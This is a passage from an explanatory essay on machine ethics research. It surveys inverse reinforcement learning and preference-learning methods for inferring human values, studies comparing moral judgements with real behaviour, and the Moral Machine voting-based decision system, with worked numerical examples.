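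In the learned reward function, eating a ghost cancels out the reward from 342 dots. The policy that produced the demonstrations was trained with a net penalty of 800 points, equal to the reward from only 80 dots. Both penalties are big enough to keep Pac-Man away from the ghosts, so we can't tell from the demonstrations which is right, just as we couldn't tell from the porter's trips whether w was 7 or 700.

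Despite this, the learned rewards produced good behaviour. Over 100 games, a policy trained on them averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten and 1,269 points per game. A policy trained only on the score averaged 1,676 points.

Demonstrations of good conduct may not be good demonstrations of how to win, so Noothigattu and colleagues kept both policies and trained a contextual bandit to switch between them. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of a few options, using some information about the current situation, and learns from the reward that follows. Here the information was the distance to the nearest edible ghost. The reward was a mixture,

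λ × (learned reward) + (1 − λ) × (game score)

with later rewards taken into account in both parts. The user chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1.

For moderate values of λ, the bandit used the score-maximising policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule. It then switched to the ghost-sparing policy, and switched back when the ghosts became dangerous again. This is sensible, because Pac-Man can only break the rule while the ghosts are edible. An observer can also see which policy is in control at any moment, which was the researchers' main reason for combining policies instead of rewards.

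As λ increased, the agent's behaviour changed more abruptly than the formula might suggest. With λ at 0.215 or below, the agent ate a lot of ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. A rough calculation shows why there is a threshold. On the scale the researchers used, a ghost is worth +200 in the score and about −930 in the learned reward. The mixture of the two changes sign when λ is 200/1,130, or about 0.18. The bandit also takes later rewards into account, which could explain why the observed threshold was higher. IRL produced a reward that penalised eating ghosts, but the user still had to decide how much that penalty should count against winning.

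### Learning from ordinary behaviour

It can be expensive to record many people doing a particular task both well and ethically. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) proposed using recordings of people doing anything, on the assumption that most human behaviour is ethical whatever its goal. The designer of a shopping robot would then only need to specify the shopping task, and the robot could learn from the recordings to help lost children.

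Their method, ethics shaping, is an alternative to IRL. It estimates how likely people are to take each action in each situation, and then adjusts the agent's ordinary reward:

- If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it, the agent gets a penalty.
- If people very often take an action and the agent is less likely to take it, the agent gets a bonus.
- Otherwise the reward stays as it was.

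The adjustment grows with the difference between the agent's policy and the human one.

In the main test, a robot crosses a 10 × 10 grid to fetch milk. The grid contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet. The robot's original reward function ignores babies, and 48,620 routes reach the milk in the minimum of 18 steps. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It even comforted more than the "human" demonstrators did, because reinforcement learning let it take the babies into account when planning its whole route.

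Those demonstrators were random walks that followed two rules with 95% probability: don't cross quiet babies, and comfort crying ones nearby. Wu and Lin also generated the data for their two driving tests from their own rules. In one test the car had to avoid injured cats in the road, and in the other it had to pick up elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic. Ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats hit and increased the number of people rescued, with little change in collisions.

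The tests therefore show that the method can learn a norm that nearly everyone in the data follows. They don't test the assumption about human behaviour, because the researchers designed the data to make it true. The cat-avoiding drivers put sparing cats ahead of avoiding collisions with other cars, and the agent would have learned from that priority whether or not real drivers shared it. The cats stood in for more serious cases, such as people injured in an accident. Rare actions also aren't always wrong. Someone carrying an inhaler should walk past the bedrooms at three in the morning, even though hardly anyone does.

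### Demonstrators who disagree

The methods so far each learn from one source of examples at a time. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines examples from demonstrators who follow different norms. It first learns a separate reward function for each demonstrator, using a form of IRL in which a neural network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's. It then learns how to weight these functions from somebody's pairwise comparisons of examples of the agent's behaviour. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible set of weights, as in Bayesian IRL, and searches for pairs whose comparison would rule out the most possibilities.

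One test simulated a burning room on a 6 × 6 grid, with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The agent's built-in reward covered only time spent at the extinguisher, and 50 demonstrations showed how to save people. The comparisons always favoured saving more people, with time at the extinguisher as a tie-breaker. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved an average of 5.76 people and spent about 40 of the 75 time steps fighting the fire. An older method that learned a single reward function from 1,000 comparisons saved an average of 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps fighting the fire. The older method had no demonstrations or built-in reward, so the two methods were not tested on equal terms.

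The norms conflicted in a larger test, where the agent delivered packages on a 16 × 16 grid. One demonstrator helped people in need, while another cleaned dirty tiles. Both avoided stepping on vases. Peschl and colleagues tried different target ratios of delivering, helping and cleaning, and most of the resulting policies came close to their targets. However, policies that gave more weight to deliveries broke more vases, because the built-in delivery reward did not account for vases.

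They then removed the delivery reward and gave the agent deliberately harmful feedback, always preferring the example with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer and fewer vases as training went on, because the feedback could only change how the two learned reward functions were mixed, and both penalised breaking vases. For example, if one function subtracts 3 points for a broken vase and the other subtracts 5, every possible mixture also subtracts points, since the weights can't be negative.

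This protects whatever the demonstrators agree on, including their shared mistakes. If neither demonstrator noticed the cleaners asleep in the basement, both reward functions would give their sleep zero weight, and so would every mixture of the two, so no amount of feedback could correct the omission. Peschl and colleagues point out that the protection against bad feedback depends on every learned reward function being safe to begin with.

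All of the demonstrations and comparisons here were also simulated. Real people are unlikely to be perfectly consistent, and when the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the policies strayed much further from the requested ratios. Performance also fell when they optimised the learned reward functions again, which suggests that these functions were partly tied to the situations the original agent had visited. The method still relied on a single person's comparisons to decide how much weight to give each demonstrator's norm.

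### What a value means, and how much it counts

Two people can disagree about which route to take because one cares more about the environment, or because they have different ideas of what is good for it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn these two differences separately. They first learn a reward function for each value, which measures how well an action serves that value, and then learn how much weight a particular agent gives each value.

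They illustrate this with two driving routes. The route through the city is quicker but wastes fuel in traffic, so it scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are

city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver takes the motorway, even though they care more about efficiency than sustainability and the city route scores better on efficiency. They would take the city route only if they gave efficiency more than 2.67 times the weight of sustainability.

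To add up values in this way, we need to know how much better one route is than another on each value. Demonstrations are poor evidence for this. If someone always chooses option a over b and c, we learn nothing about how b compares with c. So Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn what each value means from pairwise comparisons that also state the strength of the preference, as a number between 0 and 1. For efficiency, the comparison of city with motorway would be

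e^(−1.8) / (e^(−1.8) + e^(−2.1)) = 0.57

which is a slight preference for the city. For sustainability it would be 0.31, a clearer preference for the motorway. A neural network learns a reward function for each value that reproduces these numbers. Maximum entropy IRL then finds the weights from the agent's behaviour.

The first test was a simulated fire in a high-rise building, with 1,200 states and two values. "Professionalism" meant following good firefighting practice, and "proximity" meant saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. The researchers generated 10,000 comparisons for each value and created six simulated firefighters who weighted the two values differently. The method recovered every weight to within 0.002. The resulting models agreed with the firefighters on more than 99% of comparisons between randomly selected courses of action.

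The second test used a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai, with three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned what each value meant almost perfectly, and the learned policies chose the same routes as the simulated drivers, apart from ties. But some of the weights were wrong:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights of one driver | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
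| Learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

This driver cared nothing for sustainability, but the model gave it about 15% of the total weight. Faster roads in this network also use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time and one who wants to save fuel often take the same route. More recordings would not have solved the problem, because the algorithm already had the driver's exact policy rather than a sample of trips. The error became visible when the researchers compared pairs of randomly selected routes, including routes the driver would never take, and the model disagreed with the driver on 5% of the pairs.

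The model predicts the driver's routes well, but its weights misrepresent the driver's reasons for choosing them. Anyone who read the weights would conclude that the driver was mildly concerned about the environment. This is a problem for a method whose main attraction is that people can read the weights.

The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree, since fairness may mean a balance of give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another. They assume, too, that agents choose entirely by their values, except in ties, whereas a real driver might take a road because it passes a good bakery.

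A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach from individuals to whole societies. The method learns one shared meaning for each value and sorts people into clusters, each with its own weights and policy. In the apartment building, residents might all agree on what counts as quiet and prompt, while one cluster gives more weight to quiet and another to promptness.

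Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge a set of clusters in two ways. Representativeness measures how often each person's comparisons agree with the weights of their cluster, averaged over everyone. Conciseness measures how often the two most similar clusters disagree with each other. Giving every person a separate cluster could make representativeness very high. But if two of those clusters ranked 98 of 100 pairs of outcomes the same way, conciseness would be at most 0.02, and it would make sense to merge them. The algorithm has to balance the two measures. So far, they have tested it only in synthetic environments.

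### Small worlds, with the ethics chosen in advance

These experiments used quite different methods, but in all of them the researchers decided beforehand which behaviour would count as ethical or which values were at stake.

| Test | Source of the examples | What the researchers singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking game | 300 people | Giving away onions |
| Pac-Man | A trained policy with 3% random moves | Not eating ghosts |
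| Milk and driving | Simulated behaviour following written rules | Caring for babies, sparing cats, rescuing elderly people |
| Burning room and deliveries | Trained policies | Saving or helping people, cleaning, avoiding vases |
| Firefighters and road network | Simulated agents with known weights | Two values for firefighters, three for drivers |

Researchers have good reason to start with norms they write themselves, because they can then check whether the algorithm has found them. That is how we know that the model of the Shanghai driver was wrong about sustainability. Researchers can't make the same check with recordings of real people, whose norms aren't known in advance.

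However, the researchers settled much of the moral question in advance when they chose the features. In Pac-Man, IRL used only four features, one of which was the number of ghosts eaten. The method did not depend on this being a moral matter. If the researchers had penalised eating dots in the left half of the maze and added a feature for it, the same algorithm could have learned that rule instead. In their review of reinforcement learning in machine ethics, Vishwanath and colleagues found it difficult to see many of the field's test cases as specifically about ethics rather than about safety, preferences or constraints in general.

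The review also found that different teams rarely used the same tests. Researchers therefore seldom compared their ethical agents with one another's, and tended to compare them with agents that had no ethics. Those comparisons can show that a method has some effect, but not which method is best. Pac-Man is a partial exception, since two of the reviewed papers used a "vegan" version of the game in which eating ghosts is wrong.

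The cooking game involved real people, but the researchers still chose the one behaviour to study. They recorded what players did with their onions without asking what they believed or intended. Some players may have shared because they thought it was right, and others because a neighbouring chef kept asking for help.

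## Does behaviour reveal what people think is right?

The recordings of the cooking game can't show why a player left an onion on the counter. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if enough data could single it out. Reward functions in IRL usually aren't identifiable, even when everyone acts perfectly by their own standards. The problem gets much worse when people may fall short of those standards, because then watching them for longer may not help.

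### Different rewards, same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits a burglar's behaviour as well as the night porter's. Among the rest, according to The Gradient, Ng and Russell favoured functions that are zero in all but a few states. Such functions are simple, but a real person may have mild moral views about nearly everything, and the functions would miss most of them.

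A change called potential-based shaping produces endless further candidates. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Suppose Φ is 3 inside the service lift and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. The porter now gains 2.7 points for stepping into the lift and loses 3 for stepping out one step later. A loss of 3 points one step later counts for 2.7 now, so the two cancel. The same thing happens for any choice of Φ. If Φ is zero wherever trips end, all that remains is −Φ(starting state), which is the same for every route from that start. The best route therefore stays the best. But anyone who reads the new reward function will conclude that the porter loves getting into lifts and hates getting out of them.

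This is harmless if a machine only has to imitate the porter. But Skalse and Abate stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that it matters when the goal is to find out what a person values.

Some of the ambiguity is about ethics itself. Suppose one reward function penalises harm, subtracting 8 points whenever somebody wakes up, and another penalises risk, subtracting 4 points for walking past the bedrooms, whether or not anybody wakes. If walking past wakes someone half the time, the two give every policy the same expected total. Philosophers have long argued over whether a careless person who gets lucky deserves as much blame as one who doesn't, and no recording from this building could show which view the porter holds. Ng and Russell's analysis let the reward depend only on the current state. Skalse and Abate also let it depend on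 the action and its result, and find structure in the ambiguity that the earlier analysis could not capture.

Behaviour in a second building could distinguish these two reward functions. If walking past wakes someone only one time in ten, the expected penalty is 0.8 for a porter who minds harm and 4 for one who minds risk, so the first will use the corridor more readily.

### When people may be making mistakes

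So far the porter has chosen the best route, apart from random slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting things, planning badly and giving in to temptation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what we can infer about people's preferences if we don't know how rational they are.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner stands for everything that turns what the person wants into what they do, including all their biases. The person's policy is p(R). They then give the observer the best evidence that watching could provide, which is perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state. The observer must split this policy back into a planner and a reward function.

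Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. A robot that acts on its best guess at the reward function could therefore be badly wrong. They apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the robot does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as it would by making the worst possible mistake.

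Results like this usually have an easy remedy. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but scientists still draw the simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether a preference for simple explanations would pick out the right planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation. Here are three very short explanations of the porter:

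- The porter gets 1 point for doing whatever the porter in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the most points.
- The porter *loses* 1 point for doing those same things, and always takes the action with the fewest points.
- The porter wants nothing and follows a fixed script.

All three explanations predict every trip perfectly, and all are close to the shortest possible. Any planner and reward function that together produce the porter's policy contain enough information to reconstruct it, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each of these three is only a line or two longer than that program.

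A realistic explanation has to contain more. It might include that the porter dislikes waking people, overestimates the noise of the trolley and tends to forget about the nurse in flat 12, with a number for the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, change how much people will pay for something. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

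They conjecture, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation must be longer, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between cultures and within them. Another of their results is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If we reverse both parts of the realistic explanation, the porter wants to wake everybody up and reliably does the opposite. This explanation is longer only by a couple of minus signs, so we can hardly use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

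Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. The comparison is a little loose, because Hume was concerned with what is actually right, while what the porter wants is a fact about the porter, even if it's hard to establish. A machine that recovered the porter's values would still need extra assumptions to work out what is right.

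People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that we didn't get these from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions, and a machine would need some too.

### The passer-by and the beggar

Nobody seriously thinks that the porter is trying to wake everybody and failing. The ambiguity is more troublesome when several explanations are plausible.

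Suppose somebody walks past a beggar without giving anything. They may not care, they may not have noticed the beggar, they may have no cash, or they may think they ought to give but fail to do it. If they don't care, the moral reward for giving is zero or close to it. In the other three cases, it could be large.

The choice of explanation can even change the sign of the value the learner infers. In an example with invented numbers, 100 people pass the beggar and 10 of them give a coin. Parting with the coin subtracts 1 point. The learner uses the same model of noisy choice as maximum entropy IRL, so the logarithm of the odds of giving equals the value of giving minus 1.

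| What the learner assumes about the 90 who walked on | Odds of giving | Value of giving |
|---|---|---|
| All of them noticed, had a coin and chose not to give | 10 to 90 | −1.20 |
| 40 didn't notice and 40 had no cash | 10 to 10 | 1.00 |
| The same, but 8 of the other 10 thought they should give | 18 to 2 | 3.20 |

All three rows use the same recording. In the first row, passers-by appear to slightly prefer that the beggar stay poor. In the last row, the learner counts those eight people by what they thought rather than what they did.

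Further observation can settle some of this. If the beggar calls out, people can't fail to notice, and if the beggar has a card reader, a lack of cash can't explain why they don't give. But someone who doesn't care and someone who is ashamed of not giving can both still walk past. Suppose a person puts coins in their coat pocket every morning and brings them all home every evening. This suggests that they mean to give and keep failing, but only if we assume that people carry what they intend to use. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point about economists who infer preferences from choices: failing to achieve something within reach doesn't show that the person wanted to fail.

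### How far do deeds and judgements part?

Several experiments suggest that people act against what they think is right, as the ashamed passer-by did, often enough to be a problem for IRL.

*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a greater number of others, but would rather not buy one. An algorithm that learned from car sales would miss that approval. Both findings come from surveys, though, so they show a gap between what people endorse and what they say they would buy. The two answers are also consistent with each other, just as someone can think everyone should pay more tax without volunteering to pay more alone.

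FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) found in *What we say and what we do* that people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared moral judgements with behaviour using a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Students at Ghent University first rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for several in ten imaginary dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and found an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse received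 a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

In the laboratory, 84% pressed it, but only 66% of those who read the description said they would. The ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted what students said about the imaginary mice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 would mean no relationship), but did not significantly predict what students did with the real ones (1.35). However, students who had rated the sacrifices as more appropriate felt less doubt and discomfort about what they did. Their judgements seem to have affected how they felt about the act more clearly than whether they did it.

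This study started a long argument. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show a significant difference between the groups. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and said the study was far too small for that test. Plunkett and Greene combined the students' ratings in another way and found a marginal link with real behaviour, but Bostyn and Roets objected to the combined measure.

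Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) describe the 66% as people who *predicted* that they would press the button. On that reading, the gap between 66% and 84% shows that people are poor at forecasting their own behaviour, and their view of what was right may have been the same in both situations. The ten dilemmas are better evidence about moral judgement because in those the students rated what was appropriate.

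Bostyn and colleagues thought that students who pressed the button were acting out of real concern for the greater good. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, reply that the laboratory may have made people more ready to act without changing how they weighed one mouse against five. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the first explanation puts the difference in the reward function and the second puts it in the planner, and the 84% result is consistent with both.

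Bostyn's group has since replaced the mice with people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants decided whether two volunteers or one other volunteer would receive a real, painful shock. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict behaviour. The paper calls the relationship moderate, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls it "only very modest".

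Each participant then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. Bostyn reports that the first decision did not help predict the second. This is consistent with only a third switching because if, for example, 79% of people chose to shock the single volunteer each time and their two choices were unrelated, about 33% (2 × 0.79 × 0.21) would switch. As with the porter making amends for last night's disturbance, an IRL algorithm would miss this concern for fairness unless its features recorded the first round.

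Participants also had different reasons for similar acts. One spared the pair because one person suffering is better than two. Another participant thought the pair at least had each other. Some left things as they were because they refused to harm anyone, and others because they didn't want the responsibility.

Experiments with money show a similar pattern. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, put other participants' $1 bonuses on the trolley tracks in place of people. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical life-and-death dilemmas four to five years earlier, and those answers still predicted their real choices. In another experiment, reported in Jawa Pos' *Pilih Kepentingan Banyak Orang atau Hak Individu?*, 69% of 321 American adults took a dollar from one person so that five others could each receive one. But participants' scores on a questionnaire about utilitarianism,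 the view that we should do whatever brings the most benefit overall, did not predict who would do this. Answers about concrete dilemmas may predict behaviour better than agreement with a general principle does.

Together, the later studies suggest that judgements and deeds are only weakly related. The experiments predicted deeds from judgements, while IRL would have to infer judgements from deeds, but a weak relationship limits prediction in either direction. The experiments also used unusual dilemmas with small stakes. People may follow their judgements more closely in familiar situations, or less closely when doing so requires a sacrifice.

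### Putting the mistakes into the model

One reply is to model people's errors. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) infer a person's preferences and some of their biases together. One of these biases is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that.

This could explain the passer-by who brings coins and never gives them away. Suppose that a reward t days away is worth 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Giving costs 6 points today, and the beggar's meal tomorrow is worth 10 points to the passer-by. On the street, the meal counts for only 10/2 = 5, less than the cost of 6, so the passer-by keeps the coins. Ten days earlier, the cost counted for 6/11 = 0.55 and the meal for 10/12 = 0.83, so the passer-by resolved to give. With the usual discount factor γ, both numbers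 would shrink in the same proportion and the decision would be the same on both days. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both the resolution and the failure and still infer that the passer-by cares about the meal, whereas one that treats mistakes as random noise will find the same "slip" every evening and infer that the meal isn't worth much to the passer-by.

I think this is an improvement, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. Someone had to decide that the resolution expresses the passer-by's values and that walking past is the mistake. A cynic could say that resolutions are easy to make and that how people act on the street shows what they really want.

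No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate ask whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. They began with *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their 2024 paper gives exact conditions for how the real demonstrator may differ from each of three standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. The three are a demonstrator who always acts optimally, one who picks better actions with higher probability, and the maximum causal entropy model.

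Suppose people are evenly split over whether to give up 1 point now for a benefit to someone else 50 steps later. The benefit must be worth 1/0.99⁵⁰, or about 1.65 points, to them if their discount factor is 0.99, and about 13 points if it is 0.95. A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor could therefore misjudge people's concern for others by a factor of about eight, and more data would make it more confident without correcting the error.

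Skalse and Abate also summarise experiments by others. Chan and colleagues (2021) confirmed that a wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to large errors in the reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied learners that are mistaken about which options the demonstrator had, as with the passer-by without cash, and found that the results can be catastrophic. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the model of the demonstrator from data instead of writing it by hand, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

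### Watching in more places, and asking

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that if people behaved optimally, observing them under every possible set of dynamics would identify their reward function up to trivial differences, such as doubling every reward. If people may be irrational, observing them in more environments doesn't identify it, because their behaviour on any number of streets could come from a fixed script or from a planner that always does the opposite of what the person wants. Varying the environment is still useful in practice, as with the card reader, because it rules out explanations that people might actually believe.

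de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes using what we already know about a person's beliefs and other values. If Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we know that he hates anchovies, the second explanation is more likely. Likewise, if we know that the passer-by wants hungry people to eat and believes that the coin would buy food, we can infer that they see some value in giving, even if we never see them do it.

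This inference works best when people value one thing as a means to another. It helps less with a passer-by who thinks giving is simply a duty, since there may be no more basic value to infer it from. It also assumes that people's values fit together sensibly, which is another normative assumption, though a mild one. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think it's harmless.

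The most obvious way to find out whether the passer-by thinks giving is right is to ask. Asking can separate people who don't care from those who care but fail to give, which no recording of the street could do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, however, talking is behaviour too, and a fixed script can include lines of dialogue. An answer is evidence of a moral judgement only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say and would give much the same answer if asked again. These assumptions are easier to accept than the claim that people always do what they think right, but a passer-by might still say "yes, of course I should" mainly to end the conversation.

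## How does a voting system for moral dilemmas work?

Noothigattu and colleagues used the answers of 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine to build a system that makes new decisions on the visitors' behalf. These people came to the site to answer moral questions, whereas a passer-by who is asked one may say yes only to get away.

Ethicists have not agreed on principles for a programmer to put into a car. The paper therefore quotes a proposal from research on fairness in machine learning, in which Dwork and colleagues suggest falling back on an "approximation as agreed upon by society". People don't agree about moral dilemmas either, but societies have procedures, such as elections, for reaching decisions without agreement.

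The system therefore tries to choose what its voters would collectively choose, including in dilemmas that none of them has seen. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that Noothigattu and colleagues call the system's decisions "credible" but never directly say that a credible decision is an ethical one.

The system works in four steps:

1. Data collection: people compare pairs of outcomes.
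2. Learning: an algorithm fits a voter model to each person's comparisons.
3. Summarisation: the researchers combine all the voter models into one summary model.
4. Aggregation: when a new dilemma comes up, the car uses the summary model to predict how people would rank the options, and a voting rule picks the winner.

The third step is for speed, because a car whose brakes have failed doesn't have time to run 1.3 million models. The car would reach the fourth step only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

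### Thirteen dilemmas a session

A Moral Machine session has 13 dilemmas, each of which sets two groups of characters against each other. According to *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the website generates two dilemmas for each of six contrasts: humans against pets, high against low social status, women against men, young against old, fit against large, and more characters against fewer. The remaining dilemma is completely random. In the ten dilemmas that test the first five contrasts, both groups are the same size, so a visitor's answers to them provide no direct evidence of how much the number of deaths matters to that visitor.

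The training data contain 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. (Who these people were matters a great deal for what the result represents.) The model describes each group with 23 features:

- whether the group is inside the car or on the crossing
- whether it is crossing legally, crossing illegally, or crossing where there is no signal
- how many it contains of each of 20 characters, such as a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor or a dog
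- the total number of characters.

The total is the sum of the 20 counts, so it adds no information. Subtracting 1 from its weight and adding 1 to the weight of every character leaves all the scores unchanged. Even unlimited data therefore could not determine all 23 weights, although this particular ambiguity does not affect any decision.

A more serious gap is that the model has no feature for whether the car has to swerve, which Moral Machine also varied. Some visitors may always let the car go straight because they think it is worse to kill by acting than by doing nothing. The model can only explain their choices by who the victims were, where they were and whether they were obeying the signal.

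### From one person's choices to a set of weights

The voter model is a random utility model. It gives each outcome x an average score, which is the weighted sum of its features:

β·x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃

Every time the person considers an outcome, the model adds random noise to its score, and the person picks the outcome with the higher total. The noise is why the same person may answer the same question differently on different days. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the noise is normally distributed, and Noothigattu and colleagues set its variance to ½ for each outcome. The difference between two noisy scores then has a variance of 1, which gives a simple formula for the probability that the person chooses x over z:

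P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Two outcomes with equal scores each have a 50% chance. An advantage of 1 point raises the chance to 84%, and 2 points raise it to 98%.

The algorithm looks for the weights that make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, and the quantity to maximise is

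Σ log Φ(β·(chosen − rejected))

with one term for each comparison. The function has no false peaks, so an algorithm that always moves uphill can't get stuck on one. This makes the fit fast enough to repeat for more than a million people.

If the noise followed a slightly different distribution, the logistic function would replace Φ, as it also gave the odds of making a detour in maximum entropy IRL. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes the two versions as quite similar in practice. Fits of this kind have since become much more common. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) explain in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that developers who train AI systems on human feedback generally obtain the reward function by fitting a random utility model to pairwise comparisons.

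### Three residents and three routes

This small example uses invented numbers to show the whole procedure. Three residents of the apartment building vote on how the delivery robot should behave. The two features are the minutes a delivery takes and the number of people it wakes. Over several weeks, each resident answers two questions, ten times each. The first question is whether the robot should wake one person or take a quiet route that is 3 minutes longer. The second is the same, except that the quiet route is 6 minutes longer.

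Suppose a resident's model subtracts a points for each minute and b points for each person woken. The quiet route then has an advantage of b − 3a in the first question and b − 6a in the second. The nurse in flat 12 chose the quiet route nine times out of ten in the first question and five times out of ten in the second. Since Φ(1.2816) = 0.9 and Φ(0) = 0.5, the best fit satisfies

b − 3a = 1.2816

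b − 6a = 0

which gives a = 0.427 and b = 2.563. The same calculation for the other two residents completes the learning step, and the last row is the summary model, which simply averages the weights.

| | Chose quiet, 3 minutes longer | Chose quiet, 6 minutes longer | Penalty per minute | Penalty per person woken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 12 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.427 | 2.563 |
| Flat 3 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.106 | 1.159 |
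| Flat 20 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.252 | 0.233 |
| Summary model | | | 0.262 | 1.318 |

One night the robot has to choose between three routes. The corridor takes 4 minutes and wakes two people. The back stairs take 7 minutes and wake one. The lift is slow tonight, so that route takes 14 minutes, but it wakes nobody. The models score the routes as follows:

| | Corridor | Back stairs | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
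| Flat 12 | −6.83 | −5.55 | −5.98 |
| Flat 3 | −2.74 | −1.90 | −1.48 |
| Flat 20 | −1.48 | −2.00 | −3.53 |
| Summary model | −3.68 | −3.15 | −3.66 |

The summary model picks the back stairs. Each resident has a different favourite, so if the three voter models each cast one vote for their top route, the routes would tie. The Borda count gives a route one point for every route ranked below it on each voter model's list. The back stairs would get 4 points, the lift 3 and the corridor 2, so the Borda count would also pick the back stairs here.

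As in maximum entropy IRL, the weights reflect how consistently people answer as well as how much they care. The resident of flat 3 would accept a delay of 11 minutes to avoid waking one person, while the nurse would accept only 6. But the nurse's penalty for waking someone is more than twice as large, because the nurse's answers changed more sharply between the two questions, so the nurse has more influence on the average.

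In a parallel study, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers which kidney patients should get priority. Noothigattu and colleagues warn against a similar confusion there. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that treating the young patient is nine times as valuable to society.

### Why average the weights?

Ideally, the summary model would reproduce the mixture of rankings that we would get by repeatedly picking a voter at random and asking that voter to rank the options. Noothigattu and colleagues could not find a straightforward way to compute the weights that come closest to this, so they aimed for something easier. They averaged everyone's *scores*, and proved that the model with the average weights comes closer to these average scores than any other Thurstone-Mosteller model does. (They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence,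 a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.)

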